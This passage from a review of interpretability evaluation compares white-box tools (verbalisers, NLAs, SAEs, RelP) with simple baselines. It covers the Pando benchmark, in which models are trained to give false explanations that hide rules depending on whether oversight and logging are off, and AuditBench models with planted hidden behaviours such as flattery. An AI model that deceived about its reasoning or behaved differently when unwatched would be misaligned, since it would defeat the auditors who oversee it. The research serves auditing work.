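They also asked people to rate how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. The ratings did not reliably indicate which explanations helped. A rating one point higher on the seven-point scale went with a change in accuracy of between −3 and +5 points. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 papers with user studies and found a similar gap. Explanations made people feel that they understood a model better, but had mixed effects when researchers tested that understanding.

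Explanations that language models write of their own answers have done better. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed people a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and asked them to predict its answer to an altered question, such as "Do some birds fly?" in place of "Do all birds fly?" In a second phase, people also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer. The explanations improved predictions, more for some kinds of alteration than for others. Since people saw the explanations only in the second phase, practice may account for part of the gain.

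These explanations need not describe how GPT-4 reached its answer. If one mentions penguins, a reader can infer that the model has information about flightless birds and use that to predict its answers to related questions, even if the model reached its original answer some other way. Hong and Roth accept this and claim only that the explanations are useful. They also tested AI predictors, and explanations improved the stronger one's predictions about half as much as the weaker one's because the stronger one predicted better without them. AI predictors may also not use the explanation at all, a problem that *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) examines.

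### Ordinary pictures as the competitor

The simplest baseline for an interpretability tool is often a set of plain examples. A popular way to explain a unit inside an image classifier is to start with random noise and change the pixels step by step to make a picture that activates the unit as strongly as possible. Many researchers believed that these pictures, called feature visualisations, isolate exactly what a unit detects. A simpler alternative is to collect the photographs that activate the unit most.

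Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, compared feature visualisations with ordinary photographs. People looked at reference pictures for a unit and then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. In the main experiment, ten people were right 92 per cent of the time with photographs, 82 per cent with feature visualisations, and close to 50 per cent, the rate for guessing, without any reference pictures. They also answered faster with photographs than with feature visualisations. A second experiment with 23 people found the same advantage for photographs among both experts and beginners.

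If the researchers had compared feature visualisations only with no pictures, they would have reported a clear success, with a gain of about 30 points. Still, the test may favour photographs, because people can match one photograph of a dog to another without knowing whether the unit responds to the eyes, the fur or the whole animal. Supporters of feature visualisation had claimed that it was better for making these distinctions, because photographs contain many things that merely tend to occur together.

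Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested that claim. They made two versions of a photograph that strongly activated a unit, each with a square covering a different part. Participants had to choose the version that activated the unit more. The researchers recruited 50 people online for each of five conditions, which differed in the reference pictures shown: feature visualisations, photographs, a mixture of both, photographs blurred except for the most important patch, or none.

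With feature visualisations, people were right about 68 per cent of the time. How good that is depends on the comparison:

| Comparison | Accuracy | Advantage of feature visualisations |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 18 points |
| People with no reference pictures | 60% | 8 points |
| Best simple rule | 63% | 5 points |
| People with other reference pictures | 66 to 67% | 1 to 2 points |

People without reference pictures did better than guessing because they could assume that the unit responds to something prominent. The two best simple rules were to choose the version in which the square covered less of the main object, and to choose the version in which it hid the plainer area, such as blue sky. Feature visualisations helped, but apparently no more than photographs that anyone could collect from the dataset, since the last advantage in the table could easily be due to chance. The two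 lead researchers also took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the participants.

### Finding a flaw that nobody has described

In the tasks so far, people knew what to look for. An auditor may instead have to notice that a model relies on something it should ignore, such as a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this with models they had given such flaws by adding a tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a model as flawed if adding the cue to other images made it choose that class more than 85 per cent of the time, and as sound if the figure was below 10 per cent.

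They then asked 200 people to rate how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The researchers warned some of them about possible false cues and told the others nothing. People saw only the model's predictions or one of three kinds of explanation as well. SmoothGrad is a saliency map averaged over noisy copies of an image, TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user names, and the third method lists the training images that most influenced a prediction. These are the median ratings, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"):

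| Shown | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, all three explanations significantly lowered people's ratings of the flawed model compared with predictions alone. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that none of the methods worked, because a rating of 3 is neutral rather than a rejection. That is a reasonable standard for a safety check, but it understates how useful SmoothGrad and TCAV were, since the median rating with both was lower for the flawed model than for the sound one.

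The sound model is an essential control. People who saw the influential training images gave both the flawed model and the sound model a 3. If this method were compared only with predictions on the flawed model, it would seem to have alerted people to the problem, when it may just have made them more cautious about any model. Saliency methods can also raise false alarms. In a separate test without participants, their maps tended to highlight an added tag even when the model was not using it.

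*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes an automatic test for the same problem and argues that some explanations may reveal unknown cues after all. The two findings are compatible because an explanation can contain a trace of a flaw that people don't notice.

In the study with people, only participants who had both TCAV and the warning clearly rejected the flawed model. Those who had the warning but saw only predictions still gave it a 4. TCAV alone wasn't enough either, since someone has to think of a concept before the method can test it. TCAV seems to have helped people check a suspicion that the researchers had already given them.

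## Language-model tools against plain reading, prompting and simple classifiers

Tools for studying language models also have simpler alternatives. An auditor can read the model's input text, prompt the model, or train a small classifier on its activations. Comparing against these alternatives is especially important for tools that describe activations in sentences, because a language model can write a fluent and even correct description while using very little information from the activation.

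### How a verbaliser puts activations into words

Activation oracles and NLAs are both activation verbalisers. These tools take an activation from the model under study, called the target model, and insert it into a second language model, called the verbaliser, at a point where the verbaliser would normally process a word. The verbaliser then writes text as if the activation were a word it had read.

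Patchscopes, one of the earlier methods, transfers the activation for a single token (a word or part of a word). If the verbaliser is a copy of the target, the method needs no extra training, and the user only has to write a prompt with a placeholder. Latent interpretation tuning (LIT) transfers the activations for every token in the input and trains the verbaliser to answer questions about activations.

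*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a verbaliser that has to name the home country of someone called Alice. The answer may come from the target model's own knowledge, contained in its activations. It may come from the input, if the input states the country and the verbaliser can recover the input from the activations. Or it may come from the verbaliser's own knowledge or a guess. The tool reveals privileged information only in the first case.

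Verbalisers may well recover the input, since some are trained to do so. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) describes one that is first trained to reproduce the source text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, note that similar training makes activation oracles better at answering questions.

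### The same questions with only the text

Li and colleagues used six tasks from earlier work on verbalisers. Each task is to give a fact about something in the input, such as a country's currency, an athlete's sport or the constellation that contains a star. The comparison was a small-scale transcript-only baseline, in which the same language model received the original text and the question but no activations. The table shows average accuracy over the six tasks for two models with about 8 billion parameters each.

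| Method | Llama 3 | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Patchscopes did badly even though it had one attempt per layer of the verbaliser and a single attempt containing the answer counted as a success.

If a model without activations does this well, the tasks cannot show whether a verbaliser uses privileged information. The verbaliser was a copy of the target, so both had learned the same facts, and LIT would have scored about the same if it had extracted every answer from the target's activations.

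Li and colleagues tested whether the activations contain enough of the input to answer the questions. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its activations, then had an ordinary copy of Llama 3 answer from the reconstruction. With activations for every token, Llama 3 averaged 0.64, the same as with the original text. With one activation, the best version averaged about 0.31. Patchscopes scored 0.38 with all its attempts, but only about 0.10 when limited to one attempt and one layer of the target.

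LIT kept an advantage over the ordinary model on the two tasks about athletes, scoring 0.68 against 0.58 for their positions and 0.83 against 0.76 for their sports. This advantage could come from privileged information. It could also come from the scoring, which counted an answer only if it appeared within the first 20 tokens. That would favor LIT because it had learned to answer briefly and the ordinary model had not.

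### When the two models know different things

A better test gives the target knowledge that the verbaliser lacks. Li and colleagues wrote biographies of made-up people, each with a home country, a favourite food and four other attributes, and trained the target on them. In one version the attributes fitted the names, as when someone with a Japanese-sounding name comes from Japan. A second version shuffled the attributes among the people, and a third used invented names and invented attributes. These are the accuracies for home country with Llama 3:

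| Biographies | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes fit the names | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| Attributes shuffled | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Everything invented | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

LIT doubled the baseline's score in the top row, but the shuffled version shows that it did so mostly by guessing countries from names, not by reading what the target had learned. When the verbaliser read activations from the target that had learned the shuffled facts, its answers matched the original stereotyped attributes better than the ones the target had learned. The text-only model could guess in the same way, but it probably lost points for long answers.

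The researchers also reversed the test, using a verbaliser that had learned about the invented people and a target that had not. A faithful description of the target would contain none of these facts. LIT still gave answers matching them 12 to 45 per cent of the time, depending on the attribute, and Patchscopes 24 to 50 per cent. Lucky guesses account for some of these matches, since each attribute had at most ten possible values in this test, but even those guesses came from the verbaliser, not the target.

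The zeros in the bottom row are harder to interpret because they may not reflect a failure of the verbaliser. The target had learned the invented facts, but perhaps its activations did not contain them in a readable form during testing. In a related experiment with at most ten values per attribute, a linear probe trained directly on the target's activations was right only 18 to 38 per cent of the time.

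### Tests that need the activations

Under the definitions in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, a monitor that reads activations can outperform one that reads the transcript, but only on information that is in the activations and not in the input. One example is a secret trained into the model, such as the secret word of a model that plays Taboo.

*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied a verbaliser made for one model to three copies of that model, each fine-tuned with a different secret word. All three copies processed the same user message, but the verbaliser gave three different answers, so the difference must come from the models and not from recovering the input. The result doesn't show that an auditor needs the tool, because someone who played Taboo with the model might guess the word from its hints. Settling this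 would require comparing the tool with a baseline given the same budget.

A tool may deserve little credit even when it names a model's secret word correctly. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) counted how often the output for each model mentioned words that belonged to other models. Like a sham tool, this check shows how often a word appears when it is not the right answer. Most words rarely appeared in the wrong outputs, but with one base model "book" appeared in 40 per cent of the outputs for models trained on something else. Finding "book" in the output for the "book" model is therefore weak evidence that the tool detected the secret word.

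The result also depends on which model reads the text. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether NLAs could reveal things that Qwen3-8B had picked up from a document but could not report, such as the native language of an essay's author. They phrased the question to Qwen in 32 ways, giving it either the document or NLA descriptions of a few of its own activations. Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions for almost every phrasing. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was far more accurate than Qwen was with either input, just by reading the document.

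An auditor who wants to know the author's native language should therefore give the essay to Opus. Finding out whether *Qwen* has inferred the language still requires something like the NLA, and the comparison with Opus doesn't count against the tool for that purpose. However, the verbaliser is a trained copy of Qwen, so it may have made part of the inference itself.

A verbaliser's failure to mention a concept is also weak evidence that the concept is absent from the activation. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between a concept's presence in an activation and an oracle's ability to put it into words. An oracle can lack that ability even when the concept is present.

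### What good reconstruction certifies

In an NLA, a second model has to rebuild the activation from the description. This is a weaker check on the description than it seems. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in this objective requires the description to be readable or even related in meaning to the activation. They rely on a good starting point, for which Claude writes summaries of many text snippets and the verbaliser learns to produce such summaries from activations before the main training.

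Researchers tested how much the starting point matters by training NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B on altered summaries. When every summary ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, it vanished from the NLA's output within the first 12 per cent of the main training. When Claude worked a love of Carthage into the summaries, that almost disappeared too. Such remarks take up space without helping rebuild the activation.

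False summaries had a more lasting effect. The researchers told Claude to write summaries in which every statement about the text was false, and compared the resulting NLA with a normal one. A stronger Claude model then judged whether each NLA's claims were true of the text. The researchers called such claims "plausible" rather than "true" because nobody knows what the activation really represents.

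| Starting summaries | Variance explained, before → after main training | Plausible claims, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's best guesses | 0.61 → 0.70 | 21% → 7.6% |
| False statements | 0.33 → 0.68 | 0.08% → 0.7% |

The NLA that started from false summaries rebuilt the activations almost as well as the normal one, though 99.3 per cent of its claims were implausible. The normal NLA's claims also became less plausible as its reconstruction improved.

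One explanation is that a few correct words account for most of the score. Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly even when everything else was false, and an NLA trained to write only the final paragraph, which describes that last word, reached 0.67. The false claims may also have varied with the text in a consistent way that the second model learned to decode.

Good reconstruction therefore shows that the description carries information about the activation that the second model can use, but not that the words mean what an auditor would take them to mean. The score could also come mostly from the topic and the last word, which are already in the transcript. If a hidden motive accounts for only a small part of the activation, the description could omit it or get it wrong with hardly any effect on the score.

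This experiment used one small model and a fifth of the usual number of documents, and larger NLAs are more accurate. With Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6, 64 per cent of claims about a text's theme were plausible, but only 24 per cent of claims about details were. That NLA explained 0.61 of the variance, less than either of the small ones, so a higher reconstruction score doesn't mean an NLA's claims are more accurate. Bazzani and Mossing found the same mismatch within single training runs, where their NLAs became better at revealing a book's historical period for the first 100 steps and then worse, while reconstruction kept improving.

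Other tests check the wording of the descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, and the NLA's description suggested that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". They edited the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions into activations and added the difference to the model's activation. When the added difference was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although the edit worked only about half the time. This is much better evidence that the word "rabbit" in the description meant what it appeared to mean. Bazzani and Mossing instead rewarded true claims about the text during a short final phase of training, which made the descriptions more accurate. When they used this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

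### Comparing two models by their outputs

Simple methods also compete with SAEs. SAEs can be used for model diffing, which means searching for differences in behaviour between two models without choosing in advance which differences to test for. For example, an auditor might compare a model before and after fine-tuning.

*Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of finding differences between two models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts. In the simple method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, a program groups similar differences, and the language model summarises each group. The SAE method runs both sets of answers through a third model that has an SAE and picks out features that are active more often for one set. Neither method uses the internals of the two models being compared,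 so the study tests SAEs for analysing text and cannot measure privileged information.

The researchers checked each proposed difference on 500 new prompts. They measured how often it applied and how often it then pointed to the right model. Overall the two methods did about equally well, with different strengths:

- **A model trained to give risky financial advice.** Both methods found the harmful advice. The simple method's description was right every time but applied to only 3.4 per cent of prompts, while the closest SAE description was right 96.5 per cent of the time and applied to 17.2 per cent. Only the simple method noticed that the model's answers had shrunk from an average of 496 tokens to 68.
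- **Two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.** SAE descriptions were right more often, at 72 per cent against 63. They were also more literal. Where the simple method reported more tables, the SAE method reported more vertical bars and hyphens.
- **A model trained to assume that the user is a woman.** Both methods missed this.

Kempf and colleagues investigated the last case and found only 57 prompts well suited to revealing the assumption. Even on those, both the trained model and the original assumed a female user less than 7 per cent of the time, with no significant difference between them, so no method that read these answers could have found the behaviour.

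### Ordinary classifiers against SAE probes

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs as an aid to probing on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page. An SAE probe takes a small number of SAE features as input, while the ordinary probes use the activations directly.

For each task, the study used validation data to pick the best of five ordinary methods, then tested it on separate data. It then repeated the process with SAE probes among the choices, to measure what they add to a good toolkit. An SAE probe was picked for 14 of the 113 tasks, but average test performance fell slightly. SAE probes also gave no benefit on average when training data were scarce, one class was rare or many labels were wrong, and they generalised worse to altered inputs. One SAE feature detected the phrase "living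 room" almost perfectly in English but did not respond to the French translation.

The researchers also show how a weak baseline can make a tool look better than it is. When all the methods used only the last token of each text, SAE probes won on 2.2 per cent of tasks. When only the SAE probes could use every token, they won on 19.6 per cent. The figure fell to 8.7 per cent once the ordinary probes could do the same.

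A single SAE feature helped reveal wrong labels in a well-known set of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A panel of three language models later disagreed with about a quarter of the labels in a sample of 1,000. The feature was much more accurate than an ordinary probe on the mislabelled sentences, but Kantamneni and colleagues then found that the probe could also have exposed the labelling problem.

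### Prompting against steering

Steering changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations, for example by strengthening an SAE feature labelled "baseball" so that the model writes about baseball. The obvious baseline is to ask for baseball in the prompt. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these and other methods on two Gemma models. A language model rated whether each answer included the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent, and the combined score runs from 0 to 2. The benchmark also measures how well each method detects the concept in a text. This detection score is the chance that the method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

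| Method | Steering | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | 0.615 | not tested |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Word counts | not applicable | 0.914 |

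The concepts came from the SAEs' own lists of labels, which should have favoured SAEs. The SAEs' detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917 when the researchers used labelled examples to choose the feature, so many of the SAEs' labels were probably poor. Even then, SAEs only matched a classifier that counts words. Word counts may do unusually well here because a language model wrote the texts that contain the concepts and tends to repeat itself.

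Later work has narrowed the gap in steering. Wu and colleagues introduced a method that learns to detect and steer together, which scored 0.543. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, kept the SAEs but replaced the labels. They matched features to the tags users gave posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, and kept the 50 best matches per forum. When they tuned the steering strength separately for each feature, scores for several forums were close to LoRA's, though prompting still did better overall.

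The comparison with LoRA somewhat favors the features, because the LoRA score comes from the original AxBench concepts and the new labels are simpler. Prompting scores also rose with the new labels. But on the rating for whether the answer included the concept, features came close to prompting with the new labels and had not with the old ones, so the earlier result was partly due to the labels.

### What a tool can add after a tie

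A tool that only matches a simple competitor could still provide independent confirmation. Suppose a transcript reader and a verbaliser each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, an answer they agree on is right 94 per cent of the time. If the verbaliser recovers the text and reasons about it as the reader does, the two make the same mistakes, and an answer they agree on is still right only 80 per cent of the time.

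A study could distinguish these possibilities by reporting which cases each method gets wrong, and by comparing a reader and a verbaliser together with two readers together. Kantamneni and colleagues ran a similar test for SAE probes and found no gain from adding the probes. For verbalisers, the inversion experiment gives reason to expect that they share mistakes with readers, at least on questions that the text can answer.

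The other reply is that a tool may work where its competitor cannot. A classifier needs labelled examples, and a steering prompt needs a concept that somebody has already thought of. AxBench and most of the probing tests supply both, so they leave out the situation in which an SAE's ready-made list of features should help most. The case of the mislabelled sentences comes closer. The ordinary probe could find the same problem, but the researchers tried it after using the SAE to learn where to look. A fairer test would give two teams the same flawed datasets, one team using SAE features and the other using ordinary probes, and count the problems each finds in a fixed time.

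White-box tools have a similar opportunity with the model that assumed a female user. A tool would need to point to gender when applied to that model on the same 1,000 prompts, but not when applied to the original model. It would also have to compete with an auditor who uses the same budget to write better prompts.

Jørgensen and Hansen suggest using steering to test an SAE feature's label, which prompting cannot do. If strengthening the "baseball" feature makes the model write about baseball, the label is probably right. They accept that prompting is the more practical way to control a model.

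## Planted rules with true, absent or false self-explanations

Another simple alternative to a white-box tool is to ask the model why it made a decision. How well this works depends on whether the model's answer is true. Zhong and colleagues measured this in Pando, using models they had trained to explain their rules truthfully, falsely or not at all.

### The rules and the explanations

The researchers fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to answer yes-or-no questions on one of three subjects: whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a request involves a policy violation. Each question lists ten facts, which they call fields. Five have two possible values, such as new or used, and five are numbers, such as the price.

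The hidden rule is a decision tree, which checks one field after another until it reaches "yes" or "no". Its depth is the number of fields it checks, from one to four. For example, a tree of depth 1 might approve every used car. Each model learned its own randomly drawn tree from 100,000 examples, and the researchers kept only models that followed their tree in more than 95 per cent of new cases.

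In an example from Zhong and colleagues, a model answers "yes" to the policy question because oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. How it continues the phrase "yes, because" depends on its training:

| Training | Continuation |
|---|---|
| True explanations | Oversight is low, logging is off and risk is above 70 |
| No explanations | Often nothing, or a reason with little connection to the rule |
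| False explanations | The user is unauthorised, the request's complexity is above 80 and the user's trust score is below 50 |

The false explanation is convincing because everything in it is true of the request. It also hides the fact an auditor would most want to know, that the answer depends on whether anyone is watching. To write such explanations, the researchers drew a second tree that shares no fields with the real one.

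### Ten examples and at most one tool

Each test uses 100 new cases, half of them with the answer "yes". GPT-5.1 receives ten of these cases with the model's decisions, plus the output of at most one tool for those cases. It then writes its best guess at the rule the model follows, and GPT-4.1 applies that rule to the other 90 cases. Both language models and their basic instructions stay the same throughout, so differences in accuracy should come from the tool's output.

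One of the tools is black-box and supplies up to ten tokens of the model's own explanation. The main white-box tools are:

- the gradient, which measures how strongly the decision responds to the words of each field
- relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the gradient with a less noisy measure
- the logit lens, which turns the activations at each layer directly into words, as if the model stopped there
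- an SAE tool, which lists the labels of the features that most influenced the decision
- circuit tracing, which draws a graph of how features influenced one another and the decision

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) introduced relevance patching, which estimates the effect of replacing part of a model's activations with little compute. The method passes the output back through the network, using a fixed rule for each kind of layer to divide the credit among that layer's inputs. In one test on GPT-2 Large, its estimates correlated at 0.956 with the real effects, compared with 0.006 for gradient-based estimates.

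The table shows the percentage of decisions each method predicted correctly. Most figures have a 90 per cent margin of error of about 2 points. The last two rows are simple programs that use the ten examples without a language model.

| Method | No explanations | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
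| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| SAE labels | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Nearest neighbour | 65.1 | 64.7 | 66.0 |
| Voting over trees | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked better than any white-box tool. RelP scored 6.4 points more than the examples alone, its largest gain in any setting, so without the asking baseline it would look like a clear success on these models, which is an example of the elicitation confounder.

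Even with true explanations, GPT-5.1 fell well short of perfect accuracy. Ten tokens are probably too few for the longer explanations, and each explanation covers only one branch of the tree. A tree of depth 4 has 16 branches, and ten random cases cover fewer than eight of them on average.

False explanations lowered accuracy by only about 2 points, but they made GPT-5.1 name the wrong fields more often than expected by chance (21.8 per cent against 15.2 per cent). The drop in accuracy may have been small because GPT-5.1 could check any suggested rule against the ten examples.

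With SAE labels, the logit lens or circuit tracing, GPT-5.1 was about as accurate as with examples alone, or slightly less accurate. These methods serve here as rough sham tools because they gave it plenty of technical output, so RelP's gain is unlikely to come just from having more to read.

True explanations beat RelP in the main experiment. No agent in that experiment had both the model's explanation and a white-box tool, so the results don't show whether RelP would add anything to a true explanation.

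### Naming the right fields

Zhong and colleagues also checked which fields GPT-5.1 named in its rules. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of named fields that are relevant with the share of relevant fields that GPT-5.1 named. For models without explanations, RelP raised F1 by 16.8 points, from 61.6 to 78.4 per cent, while accuracy rose by only 4.7 points.

| Depth | Accuracy, examples only → RelP | Field score, examples only → RelP |
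|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4 → 96.6 | 92.5 → 98.6 |
| 2 | 83.9 → 90.4 | 75.5 → 90.2 |
| 3 | 64.5 → 70.9 | 44.5 → 67.9 |
| 4 | 57.2 → 60.8 | 34.0 → 56.7 |

Accuracy rose less because identifying the right fields gives only part of the rule. A tree of depth 4 uses four fields, but it checks one of them at 15 points and has 16 branches that each end in "yes" or "no". Specifying those endings alone takes about 15 bits, while ten yes-or-no decisions can supply at most 10. RelP's scores also don't show which values of a field lead to "yes".

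The field score may be the more useful measure for an audit. An auditor who learns that a model's answers depend on oversight and logging has found the problem, even without knowing the exact threshold for risk. But at depth 4, the rules that GPT-5.1 wrote with RelP named fewer than half of the fields that mattered.

RelP's advantage also depends on how many examples GPT-5.1 sees. With three examples, RelP raised accuracy by about 10 points for models with false explanations or none, more than twice its gain with ten. The gain shrank as the researchers increased the number of examples to 50. Such a tool is therefore most useful when a model's decisions are hard to collect.

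### What the tools respond to

One of the car models approves a car if it is used. For a used BMW, RelP scored the car's condition highest (7.85), followed by the price (6.82), and the colour lowest (0.91). The SAE tool's output for the same car included labels such as "code structure and related programming concepts".

When the researchers kept only SAE labels with words related to cars, the list included "describing condition". This label is not enough to show success, because such a feature can be active whenever a text describes an object's condition, whether or not the decision depends on it.

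To see how general this problem is, they used each tool's output to score the five two-valued fields in 80 car models. A field's RelP score is the total for its words, and its SAE score depends on the features whose labels mention the field. The table shows how much of the variation in these scores comes from which field is being scored, how much more comes from the field's value, and how much more comes from whether the model's rule uses the field.

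| Tool | Which field | Its value | Whether the rule uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Gradient | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| SAE, most distinctive features | 32.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| SAE, most influential features | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The logit lens responds mainly to which field is present, so its output is much the same whether or not the model uses that field. The same is true of the most distinctive SAE features, whose labels mentioned the car's condition on average about 123 times when the rule used it and 110 times when it did not. The main experiment used the most influential SAE features instead. Their labels hardly ever mention any of the fields, so they don't show which field is present or which one matters.

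Another calculation gives the same ranking. If a field is in one model's rule but not in another's, RelP scores it higher in the first model about 90 per cent of the time, and the gradient does so 85 per cent of the time. The logit lens and the SAE methods do so about half the time, the rate expected from guessing.

RelP and the gradient have an advantage here because they roughly measure how much the decision depends on each field's words, which is close to the definition of a field that matters.

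### Simple programs and a strong prior

The nearest-neighbour program, which copies the decision from the most similar example, did badly overall. But at depth 4, where none of the methods learned much about the rules, it scored 59.0 per cent, slightly more than GPT-5.1 with examples only and 1.8 points less than GPT-5.1 with RelP.

Voting over trees is a much stronger competitor. The program draws 200,000 random trees, discards every tree that contradicts any of the ten examples, and lets the rest vote on each new case. It works like a strong-prior baseline because it assumes the rule is a tree with at most four fields, information GPT-5.1 did not have.

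In all three settings, this program did better than GPT-5.1 did with only examples. For models with false explanations, it scored 78.5 per cent, against 78.7 for RelP. Someone who knew what kind of rule the researchers plant could therefore have matched RelP's accuracy there without looking inside the model. RelP was still better at identifying the right fields, scoring 75.6 against 70.7. RelP might also have predicted more decisions correctly if GPT-5.1 had known that the rules were trees.

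The rules are also simpler than their depth suggests, because several branches of a tree can end in the same answer. *How to train your model organism* examined 80 of the car models and found that 10 of the 20 rules of depth 2 depend on a single field. At depth 3, the best single-field rule would be right 80 per cent of the time on average, more often than GPT-5.1 was with RelP. Finding that rule requires all 100 answers, so it could not serve as a baseline in practice.

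Zhong and colleagues also had an AI agent, Claude Code, spend about 25 hours trying to improve the method. Its best version combined RelP with the model's own explanations, clearer instructions for GPT-5.1 and a list of single-field rules that fitted the examples. Accuracy on the car models rose from 80.7 per cent with RelP alone to 82.7 per cent. The examples-only agent never received the clearer instructions or the list, so some of this improvement may not come from looking inside the model.

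The improved version also mixed the two sources of evidence. When one field had by far the highest RelP score, the agent put that field's name into the start of the model's explanation. GPT-5.1 then received lines such as "no, because the mpg is 35" as the model's reasoning, although the field came from RelP.

### Fixed questions, artificial rules and a small model

Fixing the ten cases makes the comparison fair in one sense, but it excludes an obvious black-box method of changing one field at a time to see whether the decision changes. Zhong and colleagues used this method to establish which fields matter, with 10,000 random changes per field. When Claude Code proposed altering the inputs, they told it this was against the rules. The comparison therefore measures RelP's gain over the examples, not over the best black-box method with the same number of queries.

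In a blog post, *Pando a controlled benchmark for interpretability methods*, one of the researchers trusts the negative results more than the positive ones. Each field corresponds to particular words in the question, which suits methods that score words, but a hidden motive may not match any word in the prompt.

The negative results are also limited, because the researchers did not adapt the SAEs, the logit lens or circuit tracing to the fine-tuned models, and the results may depend on how the rules were planted. *How to train your model organism* retrained the 80 car models with a method that better preserved their general abilities. For one model with a rule of depth 3, accuracy with the logit lens rose from 56 to 76 per cent after retraining.

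Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, found a similar dependence with other planted behaviours. They trained models in seven ways and matched how often each showed the behaviour, but white-box tools still revealed it much more easily in some models than in others.

Results for a single model can also vary greatly by chance. When *How to train your model organism* ran the same RelP agent five times on one model, its accuracy ranged from 47 to 87 per cent. Pando's averages cover 240 models per setting, so they are far more reliable than a demonstration on one model.

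Larger models may be able to describe their own rules without any training in explanation. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices according to random preferences. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reports that the models' descriptions of these preferences correlated with the real ones at 0.54 and 0.50 before they were trained to describe them. In a similar experiment, *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) found accurate self-reports in a model with 32 billion parameters but not in models with 4 or 8 billion.

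Pando's models have only about 2 billion parameters. Asking a larger model to explain itself could be a harder baseline to beat, even if it was never trained to do so, as long as its training hasn't taught it to mislead.

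## Auditing agents on models with hidden behaviours

Unlike the agents Zhong and colleagues tested, those in AuditBench choose every question themselves, and nobody tells them what kind of behaviour to look for. Black-box tools helped them most, and white-box tools helped little. Two other projects found large gains from white-box tools, but they used weaker black-box baselines, and their training methods may have made the models unusually easy to interpret.

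### How AuditBench works

Sheshadri and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Each copy has one hidden behaviour. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in almost any conversation, while others appear only in certain situations. For example, one model gives Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback and treats everyone else normally.

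The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. For one set of models, they used 3,000 conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary conversations. For the other set, they used 40,000 invented documents about tests in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour.

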